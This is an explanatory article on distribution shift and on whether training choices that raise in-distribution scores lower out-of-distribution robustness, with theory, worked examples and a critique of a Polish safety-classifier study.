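# Whether training choices that raise in-distribution accuracy lower out-of-distribution robustness

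## Training-like data, shifted data and the scores compared

A machine-learning model is trained on one set of data and then used on another. Researchers call a systematic difference between the two a distribution shift, and it usually lowers the model's accuracy. Developers still tune their models on examples held back from the training data, because they have correct answers for those examples. This tuning might help on shifted data, make no difference, or do harm. Developers need to know which when nobody can collect correct answers for the new data in time, as can happen with a new hospital, next year's satellite images, or an online community the developers never saw.

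In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small language models (trained existing models further) to predict moderators' decisions in 15 popular communities on the discussion site Reddit. They took 10,000 comments from each, half of which moderators had removed, and trained each community's models on four fifths of its comments, keeping the rest for testing. When tested on their own communities, the models built on Mistral NeMo agreed with the moderators on 77.9% of comments on average. Models trained on other communities averaged 68.6% on r/movies, 63.7% on r/IAmA and 58% on r/askscience, where random guessing would give 50%. But on r/AskReddit, whose own models were the weakest in the study, seven of the Mistral models from other communities beat the local one.

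A distribution here means how likely each combination of input and label is. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses D for the distribution that supplies the training examples and D′ for any other. A score on held-out examples from D is an in-distribution (ID) score, and a score on examples from D′ is an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. OOD robustness means how well a model does on OOD examples. For a model tuned on r/movies comments, unseen r/movies comments are ID and r/askscience comments are OOD.

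### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input, y its label, p the training distribution and q the distribution the model is used on. The joint probability p(x, y) can be written as p(y)p(x|y) or p(x)p(y|x), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between p and q.

Under label shift, classes become more or less common while examples within each class look the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) states this as p(y) ≠ q(y) with p(x|y) = q(x|y). The Reddit models face this problem because half of their training comments were removals, whereas Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that around 5% of comments in popular communities are antisocial. Their Mistral models caught about 78% of removable comments and wrongly flagged about 22% of the others, a figure calculated from the averages. On balanced data, about 78 flags in 100 are therefore correct. If 5% of 1,000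 comments were violations, the same models would catch 39 of the 50 violations and wrongly flag about 209 other comments, so only 16 flags in 100 would be correct.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (p(x) ≠ q(x)) but the relation from input to label stays the same (p(y|x) = q(y|x)). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sentiment on two social platforms. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either platform, but the platforms carry different mixtures of posts. A change in p(y|x) itself is usually called concept shift. It is common in content moderation, where one community removes what another welcomes, and a model with no information about the new norms can get such cases right only by luck.

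*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) defines subpopulation shift as certain subgroups being more or less common in the training data than in the target data. A standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Blond men are very rare in it, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that models typically learn to use "man" as a cue for "not blond". Such a model loses accuracy on a population with more blond men, even though its training data included a few.

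"Man" is a shortcut feature here, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Such a cue can also become useless, as in a toy set-up from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). Every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while the test images combine shapes and colours evenly. A model that uses only colour to predict shape would label every ID image correctly but only a third of the OOD images.

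In hate-speech detection, slurs may play the same role as colour. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 rewrite explicit hateful tweets without slurs or open insults, and kept 375 rewrites that preserved the meaning. Two established detectors, trained only on explicit hate, reached macro F1 scores (defined below) of just 0.56 and 0.55 on these rewrites. Their larger comparison fits this explanation less well, because ordinary language models trained on explicit hate flagged almost everything in one dataset of implicit hate, which is not what one would expect from models that rely on slurs.

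These categories overlap, and authors define them differently. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) sorts all shifts into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses "label shift" for the arrival of a new class. Real cases mix several kinds of shift. In Camelyon17, a widely used set of tissue images, the training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth. The staining and imaging change with the hospital, and any cue that depends on them may become more or less useful.

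### Training, and where the choices enter

A loss measures how bad a prediction is. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (Ren, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses binary cross-entropy, the common choice for two classes. If the model gives probability p to "offensive", the loss is −log p for an offensive comment and −log(1 − p) for one that is not. An offensive comment therefore has a loss of 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.30 when p = 0.1. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average loss over the training examples. Every example counts equally unless the developer multiplies its loss by a factor for its class.

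Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes outside this process, such as the size of each adjustment or the number of passes through the data. Developers compare settings on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of the fitting. Ren and colleagues used 25,726 comments for training, 6,431 for validation and 5,323 for the final test. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in seed can give different models. The decision threshold is the probability above which the system acts. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 produces fewer false alarms and more misses without retraining.

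### What the scores measure

On their test set, Ren and colleagues report 245 missed offensive comments and 731 false alarms. The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

| | Model answers "offensive" | Model answers "normal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments | 1,862 | 245 | 2,107 |
| Normal comments | 731 | 2,485 | 3,216 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here (1,862 + 2,485) / 5,323 = 0.817. For a single class, precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct (1,862 / 2,593 = 0.718 for "offensive"), and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds (1,862 / 2,107 = 0.884). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the count of correct positives, divided by that doubled count plus all false alarms and misses (3,724 / 4,700 = 0.792 for "offensive"). The F1 score for "normal" is 0.836.

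Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, which gives 0.814 here. Micro F1 adds up the counts over all classes before computing one score, so common classes dominate. When every input has exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, which is 0.817 in this table. The two can differ when an input may have several labels, such as a post that is both vulgar and hateful.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any subgroup. If the groups are the two classes, it is 0.773, the accuracy on normal comments. Researchers more often define groups by combining the label with an attribute (blond men, for example) or by region of the world.

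Calibration asks something else, whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and makes 300 at 60% confidence and gets 62% right. Its ECE is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.065.

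Whether a model appears robust can depend on which score is used. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress, and tested them on Reddit and Twitter. On Reddit, RoBERTa's accuracy fell moderately, from 0.936 ID to 0.768, but its macro F1 collapsed from 0.883 to 0.304. On Twitter, where 43.6% of posts counted as normal, another of their models had lower accuracy than answering "normal" every time (0.409 against 0.436) but higher macro F1 (0.290 against about 0.15). (The paper gives 0.266 for the macro F1 of that baseline, but with four classes a constant answer cannot exceed 0.25.) Calibration can also improve without any change in accuracy or F1. Pall and Yadav divided the models' raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled posts from the target platform,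 which cut the average ECE from 0.364 to 0.044 but left each post's top-ranked class the same.

The labels may explain part of the collapse. Pall and Yadav converted the test sets' emotion labels, so that anger became "stress". They saw similar losses with four different groupings, but all four start from the same emotion labels, so the target itself may still have changed. Earlier hate-speech work suggests the same. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, cites a comparison of four datasets in which macro F1 fell by 2 to 30 points. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) found over 80% macro F1 in both directions between a Gab dataset and a Reddit dataset, which came from the same earlier project and used similar language.

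Two other properties are also called robustness. OOD detection means flagging unfamiliar inputs. A vision system trained on daytime images could flag every night image and still misread them, or read them well and flag none. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small changes chosen to cause an error. Ren and colleagues describe a Chinese test set, ToxiCloakCN, that swaps characters for homophones or emoji and sharply lowers the scores of existing detectors. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, class adversarial inputs as an extreme distribution shift. Even on that view, a known trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness need not hold when a model is moved to a new forum, where nobody picks the inputs to defeat it.

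### Three claims about the two scores

Arguments about ID and OOD performance tend to run three claims together.

The inheritance claim is that a better ID score brings a better OOD score. Miller and colleagues defend it for many image datasets, where OOD accuracy rises almost linearly with ID accuracy once the axes are rescaled. The claim can hold even when the gap between the scores is large, for example if every model loses 20 points on the new data but the ranking stays the same.

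The trade-off claim is that raising one score lowers the other. Teney and colleagues argue that this happens on some real datasets, where the highest OOD accuracy requires giving up some ID accuracy. They do not claim that it happens on every dataset, and in some of their plots the two scores rise together before they diverge.

The selection claim is that developers can find robust models only by measuring robustness. A trade-off between ID accuracy and robustness would be one reason for this, but the claim can hold without one. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Developers could therefore get a robust model without giving up ID accuracy, but they couldn't use the ID score to identify it.

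A drop in score on new data, such as Pall and Yadav's, is not by itself evidence about any of the three. Such evidence requires comparing at least two models or two training choices, each scored on both training-like and shifted data.

Even then the inference needs care. Suppose a developer changes one setting, and the ID score goes up while the OOD score goes down. That choice sets the scores in conflict. Whether there is an unavoidable trade-off depends on all the other things the developer could have done, since a further option may beat both settings on both scores. Some macro F1 figures from *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (2023) make the point, for three detectors trained on posts from the platform Gab:

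| Detector | Gab (ID) | Reddit | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| PEACE | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| CATCH | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

With only the first two rows to go by, a few points of OOD performance seem to cost 13 points at home. CATCH, the paper's own method, beats PEACE in every column, and the price relative to HateBERT drops to 7 points for a larger OOD gain. Whether some fourth detector would remove the price altogether, the table cannot say. (It is also an untidy comparison: HateBERT had already seen a great deal of Reddit text, CATCH uses extra labels for the group under attack, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs.)

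Teney and colleagues make the same reservation about their own experiments. The best combinations of ID and OOD accuracy they observed on Camelyon17 are a boundary only for the methods they tried. Systems that build in additional knowledge of the task exceed both their highest ID and their highest OOD accuracy. The reservation applies more strongly to small comparisons. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, compares three training recipes that rank in opposite orders on ID and OOD data. This is good evidence that ID and OOD accuracy conflict among these three, but another recipe might do better on both.

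## What theory says about when a trade-off arises

### What a distance between distributions can guarantee

The classical results on shifted data limit how far apart a model's two scores can lie. In the simplest version, which Miller and colleagues give for a model f trained on D and used on D′,

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D')$$

Here d can be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same event. The proof is one line long because "f answers correctly" is an event. It requires no assumptions about the model or the kind of shift.

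Suppose a model's ID and OOD accuracy can differ by at most d = 0.2. A model with 80% ID accuracy then has an OOD accuracy between 60% and 100%, and a model with 90% has one between 70% and 100%. The second model's OOD accuracy may be up to 40 points higher than the first's or up to 30 points lower. The bound guarantees that the model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy only when the ID gain is larger than 2d, because the weaker model's accuracy can rise by at most d on the new data and the stronger model's can fall by at most d.

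Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, developed the best-known refinement. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes it out for a source distribution S (the training data), a target T, and any model h in a class H:

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\beta$$

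The ε terms are error rates. The middle term is the largest difference between S and T in how often two models from the class disagree, and a developer can estimate it from unlabelled samples of both. The last term, β, is the lowest total error that any single model in the class achieves on the two distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes a warning from Ben-David and colleagues that if β is large, no model in the class does well on both. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) points out that estimating β requires target labels.

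A lower ID error lowers the right-hand side of the refinement, but the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the OOD error. The OOD error can rise while the bound falls, so the refinement doesn't support the inheritance claim.

### An example with two cues

In a simple example, two classes are equally common, and each input carries two cues that are independent given the label. The core cue agrees with the label 75% of the time on both ID and OOD data. The shortcut cue agrees with the label 90% of the time on ID data and a fraction q of the time on OOD data.

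When both cues point to the same class, the ID odds in favour of that class are (0.75/0.25) × (0.90/0.10), or 27 to 1. When they conflict, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of the class the shortcut points to. The most accurate rule on ID data therefore always follows the shortcut. Its accuracy is 90% ID and q OOD, while a rule that follows the core cue is 75% accurate on both.

| Shortcut's reliability on OOD data (q) | ID gain from following the shortcut | OOD gain from following the shortcut |
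|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +15 points | +20 points |
| 0.80 | +15 points | +5 points |
| 0.75 | +15 points | 0 |
| 0.40 | +15 points | −35 points |

In the second row, the shortcut rule falls from 90% accuracy to 80% on the new data, but it is still the more accurate rule. Choosing it for its higher ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy only when q is below 0.75.

A model between the two extremes that follows the shortcut in a share λ of the conflicts has an ID accuracy of 0.75 + 0.15λ and an OOD accuracy of 0.75 + (q − 0.75)λ. Across such models, OOD accuracy changes linearly with ID accuracy, rising by 1.33 points per ID point at q = 0.95 and falling by 2.33 at q = 0.40. The training data and the available models are the same in both cases, so whether OOD accuracy rises or falls with ID accuracy depends on q, which the ID data do not contain.

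The total variation distance in this example is |0.90 − q|. At q = 0.95 the distance is 0.05, and the 15-point ID gain is more than twice that, so the simple bound guarantees an OOD gain. At q = 0.40 the distance is 0.50, and the bound does not guarantee a gain.

A developer can use unlabelled OOD inputs to detect a shift, but not to tell which cue has become less accurate. The cues disagree on 30% of ID inputs and, at q = 0.40, on 55% of OOD inputs. They would also disagree on 55% of inputs if the shortcut had stayed at 90% accuracy and the core cue had dropped to about 44%. The unlabelled data would look the same in both cases, but the shortcut rule would score 40% in the first and 90% in the second.

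### The same conflict in a linear model

Teney and colleagues prove a version for regression, where the cues are numbers and a model can lean on each of them to any degree. With the symbols changed slightly, their data follow two equations:

$$y=k^\top x_{\text{core}}+\varepsilon,\qquad x_{\text{short}}=y\,\mathbf 1+a_e\circ\eta$$

The weights k are the same for ID and OOD data. Each shortcut feature is a noisy copy of the label, and the noise level a_e depends on the environment e (ID or OOD). The terms ε and η are independent noise with mean zero. Their theorem concerns a linear regression fitted on ID data. Under a mild technical condition, adding one more shortcut feature always lowers its ID risk (the expected squared error), and it raises the OOD risk if the noise level of that feature changes enough. (The theorem as printed has two terms swapped; the proof has them the right way round.)

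With one core feature x and one shortcut s, "enough" has an exact value. Let σ² be the variance of ε, let η have variance 1, and let the shortcut's noise level be a on ID data and b on OOD data. A model without the shortcut predicts kx and has risk σ² on both. The best ID model with the shortcut predicts

$$\hat y=kx+w(s-kx),\qquad w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+a^2}$$

Its error on an OOD example is (1 − w)ε − wbη, so its OOD risk is (1 − w)²σ² + w²b². This exceeds σ² when

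$$b^2>2a^2+\sigma^2,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \sigma^2+b^2>2(\sigma^2+a^2)$$

The two sides of the second form contain the variance of s − kx, the shortcut's deviation from the core prediction, on OOD and ID data. Using the shortcut therefore does harm when this variance is more than twice as large on OOD data as on ID data. With σ² = 1 and a² = 0.25, the shortcut cuts the ID risk from 1 to 0.20. If its noise variance quadruples to 1 on OOD data, the OOD risk is 0.68, which is still lower than that of the model without the shortcut. At a noise variance of 4, the OOD risk is 2.60.

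b cannot be estimated from the ID data. A developer with unlabelled OOD inputs could estimate the spread of s − kx, but would have to know which feature is the shortcut and assume that k and σ² have not changed.

### Shifts that leave one best model

In both examples the relation from input to label changes. When the two cues conflict, the shortcut is right 75% of the time on ID data and, at q = 0.40, only 18% of the time on OOD data. (Teney and colleagues use "covariate shift" for OOD data in general, but their linear model does not fit the usual definition.) Under covariate shift proper, p(y|x) stays fixed, and the conflict can disappear altogether. The risk of a model f on inputs from p is

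$$R_p(f)=\int p(x)\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x\big]\,dx$$

where ℓ is the loss. For each x there is a prediction f*(x) that minimises the inner expectation, and which prediction that is does not depend on how common x is. If the model class contains f*, then f* has the lowest risk under p and also under q.

The argument holds only if the training data covers every kind of input that occurs under q, because the ID risk doesn't measure performance on inputs that never occur under p. Unlabelled OOD inputs are enough to check this coverage, but checking that p(y|x) is unchanged requires OOD labels. The result also applies only to the optimum, so of two imperfect models, one may still do better under p and the other under q.

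The trade-off returns when the model class is too narrow. Suppose an input has the value 1, 2 or 3, the correct label is positive only for 2, and every available model answers "positive" for all values at or above some threshold. Suppose also that the three values make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the ID data, and 50%, 10% and 40% of the OOD data. The best model on ID data has its threshold at 2 and scores 90% there, but only 60% on OOD data. A model that never answers "positive" scores 60% on ID data and 90% on OOD data. A broader class could include a model that answers "positive" only for 2, which would score 100% on both.

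*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposes a remedy. Multiplying each training example's loss by q(x)/p(x) makes the average training loss an estimate of the OOD risk, so the narrow class is fitted to the OOD distribution. If the class contains f*, the weights do not change the optimum, which is one reason they can lose their effect in very flexible models.

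Label shift is an intermediate case, in which the best answer for a given input depends on how common the classes are. In the two-cue example, if both reliabilities stay the same but "offensive" makes up 5% of the OOD data instead of half, the odds in favour of "offensive" shrink by a factor of 19. They are then only 27 to 19 when both cues point to "offensive", and they favour "normal" when the cues conflict. The best OOD rule is therefore to answer "offensive" only when both cues point to it. This rule scores 96% on the OOD data and 82.5% on balanced ID data, while the shortcut rule scores 90% on both, so there is a trade-off between the two rules. The trade-off is easy to fix if the model outputs correct ID probabilities and the developer knows the new class frequencies, because the model then needs only a new decision threshold.

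### Why many models might fall on a line

None of this explains why ID and OOD accuracy should follow a regular trend across many models, as Miller and colleagues observed on several datasets. They offer a simple model of how it could happen. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean yμ and the same variance σ² in every direction. The shift changes the mean and the noise:

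$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

Δ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θᵀx, and its ID accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ is the probit, which turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If θ does not depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

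$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)\Big|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so Δ hardly affects any of the classifiers. The rest of the shift weakens the signal or strengthens the noise, which affects all the classifiers alike. Miller and colleagues simulated the case α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 with 100,000 dimensions. The slope is 0.7, so 90% ID accuracy corresponds to about 81.5% OOD accuracy. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the permitted deviation is 0.004 on the probit scale. In 100 dimensions it would be 0.14, and a model with 90% ID accuracy could have an OOD accuracy anywhere between about 78% and 85%.

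The key assumption is that the shift is independent of the models, which ID data cannot confirm. Miller and colleagues list ways this assumption can fail. An adversary could choose Δ after seeing the classifiers, or extra training data could contain information about Δ. In their simulation of this second case, adding 50 or 100 examples from a related distribution improved OOD accuracy and worsened ID accuracy.

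The line can also fail when the ID noise differs between directions and the shift adds equal noise to all of them. The resulting conflict can be large. Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and variance 1, and another has mean ±0.2 and variance 0.01, so the second has a weaker signal but much less noise. The best ID classifier puts 20 times as much weight on the second feature and reaches 98.7% accuracy. Adding noise of variance 1 to both features cuts its accuracy to 59.8%. The best OOD classifier reaches 76.9% on the noisy data and 86.0% on the clean data. Penalising large weights (ℓ2 regularisation) pushes a model from the first solution towards the second, and in Miller and colleagues' own simulation of this case, the models that did well OOD were those with a stronger penalty.

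They tested this part of the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they added noise of equal variance to every pixel of the test images, a linear fit to in-distribution accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy (R² = 0.44). When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. The theory predicted this result on real networks without having been built from it, but one comparison on one dataset is modest support. A developer can compare the covariances of in-distribution and OOD inputs without labels for the OOD inputs.

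*Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* later extended the result to a large class of regularised estimators. It shows that, under a model of shift in the features, ID and OOD performance stay monotonically related as the regularisation strength or the number of training examples varies. Different classes of estimator follow different curves, so the result cannot be used to rank models from different classes.

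Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the similarity of the models and make no assumption about the shape of the data. Their dominance condition is that the probability of a less accurate model being right where a more accurate one is wrong is at most a small ζ. Their closeness condition applies to any three models and to the six patterns in which some of them are right and some wrong. If a pattern has ID probability P, its OOD probability must be between (1 − δ₁)P − ν₁ and (1 + δ₂)P + ν₂.

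If both conditions hold with small constants, the models' ID and OOD accuracies lie near a line. Neither condition is enough alone. With perfect dominance (ζ = 0) on both distributions but without closeness, three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%. If closeness holds but mistakes are independent, the same three models can have OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%.

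Mania and Sra measured the constants for 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers built by the same procedure. Every dominance probability was below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. Closeness held with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. For three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and ζ = 0.05, these values keep the middle model within 8.4 points of the line through the other two. A calculation from their definitions, again with ζ = 0.05, shows that the same constants guarantee some OOD gain between two such models only when the ID gain is about nine points or more.

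Dominance can be checked on ID data, but the two-cue example shows that passing this check guarantees little. The core rule is right where the shortcut rule is wrong on 7.5% of ID inputs, which is within the range seen on ImageNet. At q = 0.40 the figure is 45%, where the ImageNet constants would allow about 12%. So closeness is the condition that fails, and measuring it takes labelled OOD data, which a developer could use to compute the OOD scores directly. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. For CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, δ₂ had to be 1.7, which makes the guarantee poor, yet those models lie close to a line. Mania and Sra leave open why models resemble each other.

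### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

A shortcut has to predict the label on ID data, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that features unrelated to the label can also create a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy if some training labels are wrong. In the paper's linear setting, a few signal features determine the true label, the remaining nuisance features do not affect it, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. A model that fits its training set perfectly must also reproduce the wrong labels. It cannot do this with the signal features, so it memorises those labels by giving weight to nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on new ID data, but after the shift they can push the model's score for an input across the decision boundary.

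The lower bound makes this precise. Let the model use m nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let κ measure how directly the average shift opposes those weights, and let C be the largest score that the model gives to any input it classes as positive. If C is at most τκm and each coordinate of the shift varies independently with (subgaussian) scale σ, an input classed as positive crosses to the other side with probability at least

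$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m\,(\tau\kappa-C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

The drop in score depends mainly on m, the number of nuisance features. If the shift moves each of 100 nuisance features by 0.25 and each has a weight of 0.1, the score drops by 2.5. With ten such features, it drops by only 0.25. A corollary covers models for which only some inputs have small scores. Developers can measure the weights and the scores on ID data, but to measure κ they need OOD inputs, which can be unlabeled.

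Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the training labels flipped. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. With more data, the model had more wrong labels to memorise, and it spread its weights over more nuisance features. Without label noise, larger training sets raised both accuracies.

However, the simulated shift is severe. Sanyal and colleagues built it from the trained model's own weights, moving nearly every nuisance feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers that model's accuracy. This is the adversarial case that Miller and colleagues exclude. When Sanyal and colleagues varied the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction, the relation was inverse below 45° and became positive as the angle approached 90°. They argue, correctly, that an exact right angle is unlikely in practice, but a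 random direction in 300 dimensions is typically within a few degrees of one. Stronger regularisation also raised both accuracies in the simulation, which gives the developer a way to avoid the trade-off.

Their image experiments do not use a shift fitted to each model. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an artificial link between colour and label, ID and OOD accuracy rose together at low levels of label noise and moved in opposite directions at high levels. They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs, with the type of object tied to the region of the world in 90% of the training images. The two accuracies were positively correlated when the labels were correct, but negatively correlated when the label noise rate was 0.5 and the networks fitted every training label. The correlation was positive again, though weaker, among networks that did not fit all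 of the same noisy labels, because training stopped early, the regularisation was stronger or the network was narrower.

A noise rate of 0.5 is far above what most developers would accept, and further runs suggested that both the noise and the artificial link were necessary. Under those conditions, the sign of the correlation in the satellite experiment depended on whether training continued until the model had memorised the wrong labels, which a developer can control and observe without OOD data.

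## A safety classifier retrained with class weights and with mean pooling

Theory doesn't settle whether an ordinary training choice will raise the ID score and lower the OOD score on a given task. *Baszta*, an August 2026 report by Adam Górski, Mateusz Jakalak and Rafał Jakubowski of the company Billennium, tests two such choices, class weights and mean pooling. The authors trained a classifier to flag harmful Polish text in chatbot systems, then retrained it twice with one change each time. Both changes raised the ID score and lowered the OOD score, and the authors concluded that developers must select for robustness directly.

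### The classifier and its two variants

The classifier is built on HerBERT, a Polish language model with 124 million parameters that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. A final layer gives separate probabilities for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, so a text can belong to several categories or to none. The training pool contains 26,248 texts, mostly from public Polish collections. The in-distribution score is macro F1 on a validation split of about 4,500 other texts.

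The OOD set, Gadzi Język, consists of 520 harmful requests, typically phrased as commands ("Devise a strategy...", "Write how..."). In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) count 505 that concern crime, 43 hate, 31 self-harm, 18 sexual content and 4 vulgarity. They also built Sójka, the similarly sized classifier that Górski and colleagues use for comparison, and trained it without class weights on at most 6,885 volunteer-labelled texts.

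All three versions of the Billennium classifier use focal loss. If the model gives probability p to the correct answer, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, define the loss as

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. A higher γ shrinks the loss on examples the model already gets right, so training concentrates on the hard ones. At the baseline's γ of 1.5, the loss is about 590 times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9, compared with 22 times under cross-entropy.

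The first variant weights each category by one minus the share of training texts that belong to it, which gives weights from 0.82 for sexual content to 0.94 for self-harm. As plain multipliers, these would hardly change the balance between categories. But weighted focal loss usually applies the weight to positives and one minus the weight to negatives, so a self-harm text would count about 16 times as much as a text without self-harm at the same p. Górski and colleagues say the change gives more weight to rare positives but do not specify the weight on negatives, so the strength of the intervention is unclear.

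The second variant changes the pooling operator. The baseline classifies a text from the vector of a special token that the encoder places at the start of every text. The variant uses the average of all the token vectors instead.

### Results and the authors' explanation

Górski and colleagues used 172 of the OOD requests to fit a decision threshold and a temperature (a number that divides the model's raw scores) for each category. They computed macro F1 on the other 348. The micro F1 scores come from a slightly different split of the same 520 requests.

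| Recipe | Validation macro F1 (ID) | OOD macro F1 | OOD micro F1 | OOD calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.9111 | 0.699 | 0.929 | 0.092 |
| Class weights | 0.9136 | 0.656 | 0.927 | 0.133 |
| Mean pooling | 0.9138 | 0.606 | 0.913 | 0.109 |

The three recipes rank in the opposite order on OOD macro F1 as on validation score. Mean pooling has the best validation score and the worst OOD macro F1, so a developer who chose by validation score would have picked it.

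The authors argue that class weights sharpen the decision boundary, which helps on familiar data, but that the extra confidence does not carry over to new data. They attribute the OOD loss to two categories, hate, where F1 fell from 0.575 to 0.439, and sexual content, where it fell from 0.606 to 0.462. Crime and self-harm improved slightly. On mean pooling, they suggest that the start token's vector transfers better to short commands than an average over training texts, which are mostly statements. They ran no further experiments to test either explanation.

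The calibration column is weaker evidence than it looks because the baseline's ECE of 0.092 is for its raw probabilities. The temperatures used for its F1 score raise its ECE to 0.107, nearly the same as mean pooling's.

### How much three training runs can show

The ID gains are 0.25 and 0.27 points. For comparison, the best trial in the authors' hyperparameter search used almost the same settings as the baseline (γ was 1.57, for example) and reached 0.9131, 0.20 points above the baseline. Near-identical recipes differed more on the OOD set. With thresholds fitted on all 520 requests, a model with the search's top settings scored 0.633 and the baseline scored 0.707. This gap of 0.074 exceeds the 0.043 that the authors attribute to class weights, though the two models may have differed in more than the listed settings.

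Górski and colleagues resampled the test requests to get a 95% interval for the baseline's OOD macro F1. It runs from 0.493 to 0.797, and both variants' scores fall well within it. An interval for the difference between two models can be narrower, because both are tested on the same requests. Górski and colleagues computed such paired intervals only for comparisons with Sójka, and the one for the difference in macro F1 between the baseline and Sójka is no narrower, running from −0.263 to +0.046.

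Much of this uncertainty comes from vulgarity, which has only four positive examples but makes up a fifth of the macro score. On the full set, the baseline's F1 for vulgarity is 0.571, which corresponds to two hits, two misses and one false alarm. One more miss would lower that F1 to 0.333 and the macro score by 0.048, more than the whole gap for class weights. Three other models in the study have a vulgarity F1 of 0.333. In the split used for the comparison with Sójka, three of the four positives are in the test part, so the authors fitted the vulgarity threshold on a single positive example.

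The authors point to hate and sexual content, so vulgarity may not have caused the change in score. But sexual content has only 18 positives, so a few requests can change its score substantially. The baseline's 0.606 corresponds to ten hits and five false alarms, while six hits and two false alarms would give 0.462. The fall in the hate score, which is based on 43 positives, is harder to attribute to a few requests.

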